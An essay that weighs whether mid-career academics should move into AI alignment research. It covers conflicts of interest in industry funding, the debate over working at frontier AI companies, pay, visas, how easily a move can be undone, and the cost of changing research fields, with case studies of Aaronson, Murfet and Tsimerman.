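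Pooling the money doesn't stop OpenAI from gaining legitimacy, since its name now appears in a government announcement alongside professors from Yale, MIT and Stanford. Some applicants also couldn't have refused in time, because the first round closed in September 2025 and UK AISI announced OpenAI's involvement in February 2026, when it named the winners.

Some of the research may also help the companies build better models. For example, UK AISI says that Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli's project on predictable training will also test whether a change to the design of language models can speed up training and improve performance.

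Refusing the money does harm if useful work then goes undone. For most winners, that harm would have been small, because forty-one shortlisted teams received nothing and a team that withdrew would probably have freed its grant for one of them. The harm is greater for research that depends on a company's cooperation. Even Abdalla and Abdalla concede that critical work is nearly impossible without access to systems that companies protect as trade secrets.

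Disclosure is the easiest remedy, but a weak one. A reader who learns that OpenAI paid for a study knows to be careful, but not how much to discount the results. Abdalla and Abdalla would rather end or severely limit the financial relationship.

An unrestricted gift better protects a researcher's independence, because the funder gives up control over the project. But a professor who hopes for another gift may still avoid offending the donor. Imperial Tobacco stopped sponsoring an annual conference at the University of Toronto's law faculty after students there helped bring criminal charges against a pharmacy chain for selling tobacco to a minor. A single payment covering several years gives a donor less of this power than annual renewals do.

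The Alignment Journal has more reason to be careful than an individual author, because its editors judge other people's work. When a reader asked how the journal would respond if AI companies offered support, a team member answered that the risk of being or appearing biased would outweigh the benefit. The journal would have to add a disclosure to every paper by employees of a company that supported it and make sure the editor and referees were impartial, and people would still be suspicious.

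The same team member was more open to personal donations from current or former company employees, but had not yet thought much about them. The distinction makes sense because a company's press office has no control over a former employee's donation, though someone whose wealth is mostly in Anthropic shares still benefits when Anthropic does well. The journal had enough money for its first year and hoped to attract many different donors, which would make it easier to turn any one of them down.

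### Should worried researchers work for the companies?

In his open letter of 8 October, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Yoshua Bengio (2026) urges employees to leave. He grants that employees have far more information and resources than outsiders. But he argues that safety teams aren't slowing a dangerous race, partly because their work can conflict with the companies' main goal of making the next model easier to release. He also admits that he played down the risks for years so he could keep doing work he loved.

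Bengio's letter was partly meant to recruit for his non-profit, LawZero, to which he says Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million. LawZero also has a grant from the Alignment Project, a fund that OpenAI and Anthropic support. Bengio apparently sees a difference between taking that money and working for either company.

Some employees had already left. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September with a public warning. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, notes that important staff who were staying at the company publicly agreed with him, which hadn't happened after earlier resignations. Joe Benton had left Anthropic's safety team shortly before to join METR. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, doubts that politicians will restrain the companies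 while outsiders can't see what happens inside them. He describes former colleagues who feel trapped. They expect less conscientious people to replace them if they stop, but fear they may take part in enormous harm if they continue.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith shares many of these fears but joined Anthropic. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (November 2025), he gives this technology at least a 10% chance of destroying humanity's future, and thinks no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk. He wanted to help write the document that describes how Anthropic's model Claude should behave, a job that suits a philosopher and hardly exists elsewhere. He also argues that AI companies can do good in ways that outsiders can't, for example by sharing evidence of danger from their own models.

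Carlsmith thinks the world is probably better off with Anthropic in it, but is less sure of this than he would like to be. He doesn't think his decision depends on that question, because a person can do good inside an organisation that does harm overall. A critic could answer that the safety team's good work helps make the company attractive to customers and new staff.

The sharpest disagreement is about competition. People who defend working at Anthropic say that some rivals don't want to slow down and would welcome Anthropic dropping out. Shaya Zarkesh, who led Anthropic's research infrastructure team, came to think that this reasoning makes matters worse. Zarkesh argues that Anthropic's belief that it is especially trustworthy has sped up the race and made cooperation harder (Faisal, 2026, *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Says the Lab's 'Only We Can Do AI Safely' Stance*).

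Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, makes a similar case in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026). SURA, short for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness", holds that worried employees should quit and warn the public. Scott Alexander opposes it and, as Buterin describes his position, thinks the more careful companies should build dangerous AI first, use their lead to make it safer, and release it as late as competition allows. Buterin thinks this is in practice much the same as an open race for dominance, since everyone in such a race believes they are the good side.

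Nobody can observe what Anthropic's rivals would have done without it, so the evidence won't settle this question soon, but an academic doesn't always need an answer to it. A mathematician who would prove the same theorem at a university has little ethical reason to prefer a company, though some mathematicians, such as Jacob Tsimerman, have chosen to work at one. A philosopher who wants to influence Claude's guidelines has a much better reason, and so might a psychologist who needs to study a model before its release.

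Anyone who joins an AI company would benefit from first agreeing on what they can say publicly. Carlsmith agreed with Anthropic that he would need its approval only for writing about his work there. He could write freely about everything else, including AI, as long as he made clear that he spoke only for himself. He still expected informal pressure and said he would see a serious loss of freedom as a strong reason to leave.

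Such freedoms may not last. In 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, who then wrote to its oversight bodies. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they say that OpenAI used to encourage staff to disagree openly and consult independent safety organisations, and that the firings left colleagues afraid to do things that had been a normal part of the job. This is one side of a dispute with a former employer, but how quickly they lost their jobs is relevant to a professor who is used to tenure.

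Shares create another conflict of interest. One commenter on *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* particularly wanted Carlsmith to refuse them because he might one day need to be visibly independent. A counterargument in the discussion was that a warning may be more believable from someone who stands to lose money by giving it. A visiting professor could avoid this conflict by accepting a salary but no shares.

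## What does the move cost in pay, place and visas?

A professor who moves into alignment may double their salary or give up most of a year's income, depending mainly on the employer. Many of the jobs are in the San Francisco Bay Area or London, where supporting a family costs more. Researchers from abroad also need a visa that permits the work.

### Pay by type of employer

The American Association of University Professors put the average full professor's salary at about $160,000 in 2024–25, usually for nine months' work. Economists tend to earn more and philosophers less. The other figures here are approximate, exclude bonuses and shares, and come mostly from job advertisements and official pay scales from 2025 and early 2026.

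| Post | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| University chair | $160,000 on average | Often £75,000 to £110,000 |
| Alignment researcher at Anthropic | From about $315,000 | From about £250,000 |
| Research non-profit | $100,000 to $190,000 at FAR.AI | £100,000 to £200,000 at Apollo Research |
| Government institute | Just under $200,000 at the top of the general federal scale | £65,000 to £145,000 at AISI |
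| Fellowship | $5,000 a month at MATS, $3,850 a week at Anthropic | £2,310 a week at Anthropic |

Transformer reports that the average doctoral stipend in computer science is about a fifth of the median technical salary at OpenAI. This comparison overstates the gap between university and company pay for professors, who earn several times a doctoral stipend. The company figures also apply only to people who get the job, and many good historians and biologists would fail the hiring tests.

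AISI's top figure exceeds what most British professors earn, but less than half of it is basic civil service salary, and the rest is an allowance for technical skills. The government contributes about 29% of only the basic salary to a pension, so a researcher on £145,000 gets about £20,000 a year towards a pension. A British professor on £100,000 in the main pension scheme for older universities gets £14,500.

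Pay varies most among fellowships. Anthropic's pays at a rate of about $200,000 a year, more than most professors earn, but lasts only four months. MATS pays at a rate of $60,000 a year plus housing, which suits a recent graduate better than a parent. *A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent* argues that such programmes fail mid-career professionals, because it is "a bit unreasonable" to expect an established person to resign and take a large pay cut for three months with no job guaranteed afterwards. The post suggests inviting people with strong records to a short workshop, then offering those who want to switch a grant to live on. It asks whether this would work for mathematicians and physicists.

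One commenter replied that requiring sacrifices from people entering the field might be useful because it selects those who are committed, but conceded that family obligations could stop even a very committed person. A large pay cut also selects people with savings or a well-paid partner, neither of which has much to do with how good their research would be.

### A family from Pittsburgh

Suppose a professor in Pittsburgh earns $130,000, owns a house, and has two children at school and a partner who earns $60,000. A non-profit in Berkeley offers a one-year fellowship at $110,000 without benefits. A frontier AI company nearby offers $320,000, with a pension contribution and health insurance worth about as much as the university's. The table shows how each offer would change the family's finances over a year, before tax, based on rough assumptions about rent and moving costs.

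| | Fellowship | Company |
|---|---|---|
| Pay compared with the professor's salary | −$20,000 | +$190,000 |
| University pension contributions, at 10% of salary | −$13,000 | No change |
| Employer's share of family health insurance | −$20,000 | No change |
| Rent of $5,000 a month, less $2,000 a month from letting the house | −$36,000 | −$36,000 |
| Moving and trips home | −$8,000 | −$8,000 |
| **Total if the partner keeps their job** | **−$97,000** | **+$146,000** |
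| **Total if the partner gives it up** | **−$157,000** | **+$86,000** |

The fellowship pays $20,000 less than the university, but the family ends up at least $97,000 worse off. The partner's job matters more than any other item in the fellowship column. Academic couples know this as the "two-body problem" of finding two faculty jobs at the same institution. State schools in Berkeley are free, but if the partner had stopped working, two private school places at $35,000 each would use up most of the gain from the company job.

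A sabbatical can greatly reduce the family's loss. Many American universities pay half salary for a full year's leave. If this one did so, kept paying for health insurance and let the professor accept the stipend, the family would recover $65,000 in salary, $20,000 in insurance and $6,500 in pension contributions. The fellowship would then cost the family about $5,500, provided the partner kept working.

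London can be easier for a family that already lives in Britain. For example, a Sheffield professor on £80,000, whose partner can keep their job, would be paid about £40,000 more for a year at Anthropic's London rate. The family would lose £11,600 in pension contributions and might spend £21,600 on extra rent and £3,000 on the move, leaving it about £4,000 better off. On a £60,000 stipend, the family would be about £56,000 worse off over the same year. The National Health Service covers the family in either city. The professor could also rent a room in London for four nights a week so that the children wouldn't have to change schools.

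### Why Berkeley and London?

AI companies came early to London and the San Francisco Bay Area, and the rest of the field grew around them. DeepMind started in London in 2010. London also has AISI, and Oxford, where Nick Bostrom worked, is about an hour away by train. OpenAI and Anthropic are in San Francisco, and MIRI and Stuart Russell's research centre are 13 miles away in Berkeley. New organisations have since had a reason to open in these places, because they could find staff, funders and people to talk to there.

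Even an organisation led by a professor from elsewhere may choose the Bay Area. According to Be Giant's *Canada's star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence*, the Mathematical AI Safety Institute, which the Toronto professor Jacob Tsimerman announced in September 2026, will be there, close to the AI companies and many safety organisations. Its first full research semester starts in January 2027, with seminars, working groups and guest lectures meant to teach newcomers existing theories quickly. A mathematician could take leave for one semester more easily than move permanently, though a partner's employer may not offer leave.

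Newcomers benefit from being there mostly through conversation. They hear about unfinished results, learn which ideas have already failed and get to know possible employers. Nobody seems to have studied how much this improves alignment research, but there is evidence from other work.

In 2023 Yiling Lin, Carl Benedikt Frey and Lingfei Wu used about 20 million papers and 4 million patents to compare teams in one place with teams spread across several. The scattered teams were less likely to produce breakthroughs, and their members collaborated less on conceptual tasks such as designing the research. The comparison wasn't an experiment, so the teams may have differed in other ways. The finding should be more of a concern for an economist who hopes to choose definitions of honesty with a distant colleague than for one who has already agreed on a model and only needs to solve it.

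Natalia Emanuel, Emma Harrington and Amanda Pallais studied software engineers at a large company. Those who sat near their teammates received about a fifth more online comments on their code but wrote less code. Output fell most among senior engineers, who spent time helping others. A senior physicist new to alignment needs the kind of help a junior engineer needs, so the first few months may be the best time to work in person.

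Part-time presence may be enough after that. In an experiment at the Chinese travel company Trip.com, Nicholas Bloom, Ruobing Han and James Liang let about half of some 1,600 employees work from home two days a week. Their performance did not suffer, and resignations fell by a third. But these employees still saw colleagues three days a week, and a professor who visits Berkeley twice a year would see them far less often.

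Some employers accept remote work. Anthropic let its 2026 fellows work from anywhere in the United States, Britain or Canada, and researchers with a grant from the British government's Alignment Project could stay at their own universities.

### A visa with a $100,000 fee

The H-1B is the main American work visa for jobs that require a degree. An employer applies on behalf of a particular person, who may work only for that employer, initially for up to three years. Most employers compete for 85,000 places a year in a lottery, which since early 2026 has favoured better-paid jobs. They register candidates in March for jobs that begin in October, so somebody who gets an offer from a company in April may wait 18 months to start.

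Universities and government research organisations are exempt from the limit and can apply at any time. The same is true of non-profits if research is one of their fundamental activities. This exemption should help an organisation that tests AI models more than one that campaigns for regulation.

In September 2025 President Trump ordered employers to pay $100,000 with each new petition for an H-1B worker who was outside the country. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Restriction on Entry of Certain Nonimmigrant Workers* (2025), allows exceptions in the national interest but has no general exemption for universities or non-profits. Pavithran (2026), in *Trump extends $100,000 H-1B fee order*, puts the usual fees at about $2,000 to $5,000 and notes that the order generally did not apply to foreign students already in the United States. It therefore most affects people established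 abroad. An American university would have to pay the charge to hire a professor from Warsaw, but usually not to hire a Polish student who had just finished a doctorate in Chicago.

Over a three-year job, the fee comes to about $33,000 a year. For a one-year trial at $110,000, it would nearly double the cost of employing the researcher.

The courts have blocked the $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas for now. Judge Leo Sorokin ruled against it in June 2026 after 20 states sued, according to CBS News' *Judge voids Trump's $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas* (2026). In July an appeals court refused to suspend his ruling, according to Raymond's *Appeals court rejects Trump bid to halt $100,000 H-1B visa fee ruling* (2026). Trump still extended the order imposing the fee for another year in September, while the government's appeal continued. A dean hiring from abroad for 2027 therefore can't be sure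 how much the visa will cost.

The government is also trying to impose a fee by ordinary regulation. The Department of Homeland Security's *Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions* (2026), proposed in August, would charge $103,265 for every petition that counts towards the annual limit. Petitions from universities, government research organisations and certain non-profit research organisations would be exempt, as Xinhua explains in *U.S. Homeland Security proposes H-1B fee* (2026). For a frontier AI company hiring the researcher on $320,000, the fee would equal about a third of a year's salary. The company could probably afford this, but a safety start-up with five employees might not be able to.

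### Routes that suit a trial

Other visas avoid the H-1B lottery and the $100,000 charge. The conditions here are those of early 2026.

| Route | Length of stay | Use for a short trial | Independent or non-profit work |
|---|---|---|---|
| US H-1B | Up to 3 years at first, usually 6 in total | Poor | Only for the employer that applied; no independent work |
| US O-1A | Up to 3 years, then extensions | Good for someone with a strong record | A non-profit can apply; a researcher needs an American employer or agent |
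| US J-1 research scholar | Up to 5 years | Good | Only through an approved sponsor, usually a university |
| UK Global Talent | Up to 5 years, in whole years chosen by the applicant | Good | Allows both, including self-employment |
| UK visitor rules for academics | Up to 12 months | Good for a paid sabbatical | Allows the academic's own research, but no British salary |
| Canada's exemption for visiting researchers | 120 days, once in 12 months | Very good | Only for a project at a public university or an affiliated research institution |

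The O-1A visa is for people with "extraordinary ability" in science, education, business or athletics. An applicant without a prize on the level of a Nobel must usually meet at least three of eight criteria, which include refereeing other people's work, publishing scholarly articles and making original contributions of major significance. Many full professors could meet three. But the visa is for continuing work in the area of that ability, which is harder to show after a change of field. A probability theorist who wants to prove theorems about AI systems could show it easily, but a marine biologist who wants to evaluate chatbots would find it much harder.

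A J-1 visa suits a visit to a university such as Berkeley, and the researcher can keep a post at home. It doesn't allow a visitor to leave the university for a nearby non-profit halfway through the year. Some visitors, including those whose governments paid for the exchange, must also spend two years in their home country before they can get an H-1B or a green card, unless they get a waiver. Anyone who hopes a trial will lead to a permanent American job has reason to check whether this rule applies to them before accepting.

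Whether a researcher's partner can work depends on the researcher's visa. A J-1 visitor's partner can apply for permission to work. An H-1B worker's partner normally can't work until the family has made progress towards a green card, and an O-1A researcher's partner can't work on that visa. On an O-1A, a foreign family like the one in Pittsburgh could lose the partner's $60,000 salary unless the partner got a work visa too.

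Britain's Global Talent visa gives an outsider the most freedom. The applicant doesn't need a job offer, and their partner can work. An academic can qualify through a senior university appointment, certain fellowships or a review by a body such as the Royal Society or the British Academy, so twenty years in their original field count in full. The researcher can join a non-profit or work alone, but to renew the visa they must show income from the field in which they qualified. A family of four pays a health surcharge of about £3,600 a year on top of the visa fees.

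Foreign researchers can find it harder to join a government institute than to visit one. Most American federal jobs require citizenship. British civil service posts normally have nationality rules and security checks, though AISI has invited people who don't meet the standard nationality requirements to apply.

### Mid-career applicants from other countries

A stipend that is generous by the standards of a researcher's home country can be inadequate where the fellowship is based. A full professor at a Polish public university is guaranteed a salary of about 10,000 zloty a month, or roughly $2,700. A fellowship paying $5,000 a month would almost double that, but rent for a family home in Berkeley would take all of it. A professor who left their family in Poland would have to pay for two households.

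Polish professors can work in Paris or Berlin without a visa, but since Brexit they usually need one for London. Even a remote fellowship may not remove the visa problem. Anthropic's 2026 programme required fellows to live in the United States, Britain or Canada and already have the right to work there, and it did not sponsor visas. An American entry ban announced in June 2025 closed most routes into the United States for Iranian mathematicians, whatever their record.

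Some obstacles remain after a researcher gets a visa. Aleksei Khvostov, who has more than 15 years' work experience and is trying to enter AI safety from media and editorial work, argues that mid-career people from outside the English-speaking world face different constraints. The field's material assumes that readers know effective altruist or LessWrong culture, American and British career conventions, and a particular style of public argument. Translating the material would not by itself explain these to readers. Khvostov also finds the advice to "write publicly" too vague, and wants examples of projects that employers can assess, such as a small evaluation of an AI model or code that others can rerun.

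These are one person's forum comments, and a professor with papers in English has better evidence of ability than most applicants. But a Brazilian economist may not know that it is normal to email a research director directly, or that an American employer expects a two-page summary instead of a full academic CV. Khvostov suggests local programmes for skilled mid-career people. A group at a university in São Paulo could teach these conventions and give the economist colleagues to work with. The economist's partner would not have to resign and their children would not have to change schools, but the group could not provide a work permit for a job in Berkeley.

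## Can a researcher leave a field and come back?

A tenured researcher who takes leave can usually return to the same job within a year or two, but one who resigns has no right to return. Even a job held open may have changed, because some grants will have ended and the department will have got used to managing without the researcher.

### From a side project to a resignation

The table ranks the ways of moving by how easy they are to undo, easiest first. The rules are typical of American research universities, though each university has its own and a dean can often make exceptions.

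| Way of moving | Usual rule | What is hard to get back |
|---|---|---|
| Side project | Unpaid research needs no permission; paid outside work may take up about one day a week | The papers the researcher would have written instead |
| Sabbatical | A semester on full pay or a year on half pay after six years' service, followed by a year back at work | Some momentum in a laboratory |
| Unpaid leave | One year at a time, often with a limit of two years in a row | Grants and students, especially in the second year |
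| Part-time or joint post | The researcher and the university negotiate | The share of the post given up, once somebody else has it |
| Resignation | No right to return | The post itself |

British universities more often give a single term or semester of paid research leave and decide case by case about anything longer. Even Henry Kissinger had to give up his Harvard professorship in 1971 to stay in the White House, because Harvard limited leave to two years.

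Some ways to try the field require little leave. Sydney Mathematical Research Institute's *Focus Period, ‘Mathematical Science of AI Safety’* describes a six-week programme in November and December 2025, close to the end of the Australian teaching year. It was for mathematicians who wanted to contribute but had no clear way to start. Participants who disliked the subject could have returned to their previous research before Christmas.

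A longer absence harms students first, since they need supervision every month. Grants last longer, and a funder may let a project run an extra year without more money, but a professor who stops applying may wait a year or two after returning for the next award. The publication record suffers last, because papers submitted before the researcher left will keep appearing for a while. The gap in the CV may therefore open only after the researcher returns and is applying for grants again.

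Technical knowledge goes out of date fastest in fields that depend on new instruments or methods. A molecular biologist who spends three years away may need to learn new techniques from a postdoc, while a moral philosopher will probably find that the main debates have changed little.

### When is a trial worth making?

A simple model helps to show how much a way back matters. Let p be the chance that the move succeeds. Let G be the gain if it does, compared with never having left, and d the loss if it fails and the researcher returns. A trial is worth making when

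pG > (1 − p)d

Equivalently, d must be less than p/(1 − p) times G. If p is 0.3, the loss must be below about 43% of the gain. If p is 0.1, the limit falls to 11%, and if p is 0.5, any loss smaller than the gain is acceptable.

A researcher can also use a small trial, such as a side project, to decide whether to resign. Suppose a successful move would gain 100 points, a failed one would lose 80, and the chance of success is 30%. Resigning straight away loses 26 points on average (0.3 × 100 − 0.7 × 80). Now suppose that doing a side project first subtracts 3 points and correctly predicts whether the move would succeed 80% of the time. The side project goes well 38% of the time, and the chance of success is then 63%. Resigning only if it goes well gains about 10 points on average (0.24 × 100 − 0.14 × 80 − 3).

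These numbers are invented, and a real side project may be less predictive. Enjoying a few evenings a week on a theorem about AI supervision is weak evidence that someone would enjoy working for a company in San Francisco. A longer trial gives better evidence and more time to succeed, but it makes coming back harder.

The model leaves out what the researcher loses whether or not the move succeeds, such as salary or a partner's job. It treats every move as a success or a failure, although someone may return to their old field and keep working on alignment part-time. It also gives a loss of 80 points the same weight as a gain of 80 points, though most people with a mortgage would mind the loss more than they would welcome the gain. G may also be smaller for the researcher than for everyone else, so a funder who thinks a good theorist could make AI safer might want to pay for a trial that the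 theorist would sensibly decline.

### How much does changing direction cost?

The best evidence on the penalty for changing fields comes from "The pivot penalty in research", which Ryan Hill and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2025. They analysed more than 25 million scientific papers published between 1970 and 2020, and over a million American patents. For each paper, they compared the journals in its reference list with the journals its authors had cited before, and scored the difference from 0 (the same mix of journals) to 1 (no overlap).

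Suppose 60% of an economist's past references are to one journal and 40% are to another. In a new paper, half of the references are to the first journal and half are to a machine learning conference. The paper's score is one minus the cosine of the angle between the two lists, treated as vectors, which is about 0.41.

Hill and colleagues then checked how often papers were among the 5% most cited in their field and year. Of the papers from 2020, 7.4% of those closest to their authors' earlier work reached the top 5%, compared with 2.2% of those furthest from it. The penalty for moving away from earlier work has grown over the past fifty years, and it appears across fields and career stages, so senior researchers face it too.

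One possible explanation is that people change direction when their research is already going badly. To test this, the team looked at events that researchers had not chosen. Some had built on another group's paper that was later retracted. The retraction pushed them towards new subjects, and the impact of their work fell. COVID-19 pulled many others into a new subject in 2020. Papers about the virus were heavily cited, but those by researchers whose earlier work was further from the subject did worse than those by researchers with closer backgrounds. Alignment may be similar, since a popular topic can help everyone who works on it and still favour those with relevant experience.

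Fewer citations could mean that the work is worse or that readers in the new field don't know the author. Hill and colleagues found signs that the work itself suffers. Papers further from their authors' past research drew less on established combinations of knowledge. Patents further from their inventors' past work had less market impact, even though investors have little reason to care which academic community an inventor belongs to. Preprints further from their authors' past research were also less likely to reach a journal, though referees might be rejecting either weak work or unfamiliar names. The study doesn't show how much of the penalty comes from weaker work and how much from unfamiliarity.

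*The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) found evidence for both explanations among applicants to doctoral programmes, who have almost no reputation to lose. Applicants who were changing discipline were less likely to be admitted. A recommendation from someone who published in the new discipline seemed to remove about three-quarters of that penalty, which suggests that admissions committees respond to a familiar name. But the discipline-changers who got in were also less likely to graduate, and no more likely to produce exceptional research. A professor might get similar help from a coauthor who is known in alignment, though Hill and colleagues still found a penalty among people who worked in teams, so a coauthor is unlikely to remove all of it.

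An anonymous reviewer of an earlier version, in *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), praised the data but thought the study should have explored the benefits of changing direction more. The reviewer suggested that the rewards might come later, and questioned measuring how far researchers move by journals instead of fields. Measuring by journals affects how moves into alignment are counted. The paper on sandbagging by Bergemann, Koh and Morris uses ordinary mechanism design, so if most of its references are to economics journals, it would count as a short move despite its new subject. An economist who starts training neural networks would move much further on this measure. The study therefore gives outsiders some reason to begin with problems that suit their existing methods.

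The penalty is also an average over individual papers, so it doesn't show how a career develops after ten papers in the new field, or what happens to someone who returns to their old field after two.

### Aaronson's leave

Scott Aaronson is the best-documented example of a planned return. In *OpenAI!*, he announced in June 2022 that he was taking a year's leave from the University of Texas at Austin. He had worked mainly on quantum computing and the theory of what computers can do efficiently. His new job was to work out what that theory could contribute to AI safety, and he admitted that he didn't know.

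He limited the move in other ways too. Five months later, in a talk to students in Austin published as *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*, he said he was doing most of the work from there, although OpenAI is in San Francisco.

His research included a way of watermarking text from language models, which he discussed in an interview with Filan (2023). A model normally chooses each word partly at random. The scheme would instead have it choose using numbers that look random to a reader but that somebody with a secret key can recognise. Theoretical computer scientists have studied such numbers for decades, so the problem suited his training. Larger questions, such as how to define mathematically what it means for an AI system to be good, proved much harder.

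Aaronson's leave grew to two years. In *Openness on OpenAI*, he recounted that OpenAI split up the team that had hosted him in May 2024, shortly before his leave was due to end. He also wrote that he wasn't sure his overall view of the importance of AI safety had changed during his time at OpenAI. He went back to Texas, still follows both subjects, and now advises the Alignment Journal.

Aaronson was about to leave anyway when the reorganisation came, but if it had come in his first month, it could have ended the project. Hosts remain unpredictable. In July, Stan (2026, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*) reported that OpenAI was merging its safety and research groups as its head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, left. A professor arranging a leave can ask who will supervise the work if the host reorganises, and whether the university would take them back early.

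### Murfet's resignation

Daniel Murfet worked on his new subject for years at the University of Melbourne before giving up his permanent post there. His doubts about pure mathematics began after DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. He came to think that a computer might one day reproduce the work of his whole career in seconds, and he gradually cared less about his old problems. Most mathematicians around him considered deep learning a fad.

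Daniel Murfet turned to a statistical theory of learning that used the geometry he already knew. When the non-profit Timaeus announced its launch in 2023, it credited him with establishing its research agenda, though he was still at the University of Melbourne. He left academia in early 2025 to direct research at Timaeus, according to his profile, *Daniel Murfet (Dan)*, on the MATS training programme's website.

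By then he could judge his chance of success much better than a mathematician who resigns after reading a few forum posts. His employer still changed within about eighteen months, when Timaeus joined researchers from Britain's AI Security Institute in June 2026 to form Resolution, with Murfet on the founding team. Resolution's main office is in Berkeley, but it planned from the start to have researchers in Melbourne too, so his new career doesn't depend on living in California.

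If Murfet wanted to return, his work on statistical learning might interest a mathematics or statistics department, but he would have to compete for a job like anyone else.

### Tsimerman and the Mathematical AI Safety Institute

Jacob Tsimerman moved much faster, announcing in July 2026, within hours of receiving the Fields Medal, that he was going to OpenAI to work on safety. Accounts differ on whether he left the University of Toronto. BetaKit's *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math’s highest prize* (2026) reported that he was leaving the university, and mathbabe's *AI Skeptics* (2026) described a decision to leave his professorship. But Hemmadi's *Fields-winning Canadian math researcher launches AI safety institute* (2026) reported that he had taken a leave of absence, and reports in September still called him a Toronto professor.

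By then he had also co-founded the Mathematical AI Safety Institute (MAISI), where he is scientific director. He announced the institute less than two months after the OpenAI job, and it is unclear from the September reports whether he still works at OpenAI. In July he had told the *Toronto Star* that the best place for him to work on AI safety was inside a machine learning lab, so the institute is either an addition to that plan or a quick change of mind.

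Tsimerman had tried leaving mathematics before. As a graduate student, he spent two months at the trading firm Jane Street and worked part-time for another investment company. He liked the hard problems and clever colleagues, but Quanta Magazine reports that he preferred the freedom of longer research projects and went back. He did not reconsider leaving for more than a decade.

The Fields Medal makes the later trial almost as safe. Many mathematics departments would gladly hire him even after several years away, so his d is close to zero. The medal doesn't make him good at alignment, and the machine learning professor Luca Ambrogioni compared the OpenAI appointment to "hiring Lionel Messi as project manager".

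MAISI may also give less famous mathematicians a chance to try the field. It plans to bring up to 30 mathematics faculty to the Bay Area for a semester to learn from and work with people developing the most advanced models. Coefficient Giving has provided an initial US$10 million. The visitors can judge the field together, which may be less awkward than arriving alone at a company.

The institute's approach to publication suits returning academics less well. Tsimerman is willing to release ideas as lecture notes or blog posts when peer review would be too slow. "We really aren't interested in credit at all," he told Be Giant. That makes sense for someone in a hurry who has already won the highest award in his field. An associate professor seeking promotion would do well to agree beforehand on one result to write up as a paper.

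### The people nobody hears from

All three men are theorists, and none had to close a laboratory. A neuroscientist with six staff and a colony of mice would find it much harder to arrange even a year's leave. The three men were also well known in their fields before they moved, and each found something useful to do.

Nobody seems to have published an account by a senior outsider who tried alignment, was disappointed and returned to their old field. Such people almost certainly exist, but they have little reason to write about it. A professor's colleagues may never have noticed that a sabbatical was spent on alignment, and a researcher who was unhappy at a non-profit may want to stay friends with its staff. Some professionals told interviewers in 2026 that their efforts to enter AI safety were becoming unsustainable, but most had never got in, so their experience doesn't show what returning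 is like.

This gap makes both p and d hard to estimate. Leaving is safer than it looks if most failed trials end in a quiet return to normal work, but riskier than the three public cases suggest if some end in a lost grant and a stalled career. MAISI could help by following all its first visitors for several years and publishing what happened to those who did not stay in the field.

### Will the old field still be there?

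The decision also depends on how AI changes the researcher's original field. Tsimerman told Quanta that he expects AI to be better than mathematicians at mathematics within two years. He has stopped taking graduate students because he fears that students who begin conventional projects now will be training for careers that may not exist.

The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #77* describes how an Anthropic employee used Fable to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, an 87-year-old claim about when a polynomial map can be reversed. Hundreds of mathematicians had tried to settle it.

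The effect on the decision depends on whether AI also reduces the value of human work on alignment. Suppose the rest of a mathematician's career is worth 100 points if they never leave, 150 if they succeed in alignment, and 60 if they try it and come back. The gain is 50 and the loss 40, so the move needs at least a 44% chance of success. Changes in AI would alter that threshold as follows:

| What AI does | Stay | Succeed in alignment | Leave and return | Chance of success needed |
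|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 150 | 60 | 44% |
| Halves the value of mathematical careers | 50 | 150 | 30 | 17% |
| Halves the value of both kinds of work | 50 | 75 | 30 | 44% |

A number theorist who moves into alignment to prove other people's theorems may end up in the last row, especially as Resolution and others are investing heavily in automating that work. Someone who moves in order to choose which questions to study is more likely to be in the middle row, at least for a few years.

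Mathematicians disagree about whether their field is losing its value. Tsimerman says he enjoys being the first to solve hard problems, and an AI system that always solved them sooner would spoil that. A mathematician who mainly wants to understand why a theorem is true may be happy to learn it from a machine. Geologists and archaeologists have less reason to worry for now, because people still have to collect rocks and dig trenches.

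Forecasts of rapid AI progress affect the timing of a move as well as its value. According to Resolution, superintelligence may arrive in the next few years. A researcher who agrees has little reason to wait for a sabbatical in 2030, and a reputation that would benefit them over twenty years matters less. But they also have less time to do useful work after learning the field. Resolution similarly argues that organisations that exchange ideas only every six months would get very few rounds of discussion before it was too late.

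A researcher who resigns because of a three-year forecast could be without a post for much longer than three years if the forecast is wrong. Taking leave lets them act on the forecast and keep their post while they wait to see whether it comes true. A two-year leave that began in the summer of 2026 would end in the summer of 2028, when Tsimerman's prediction about mathematics falls due.
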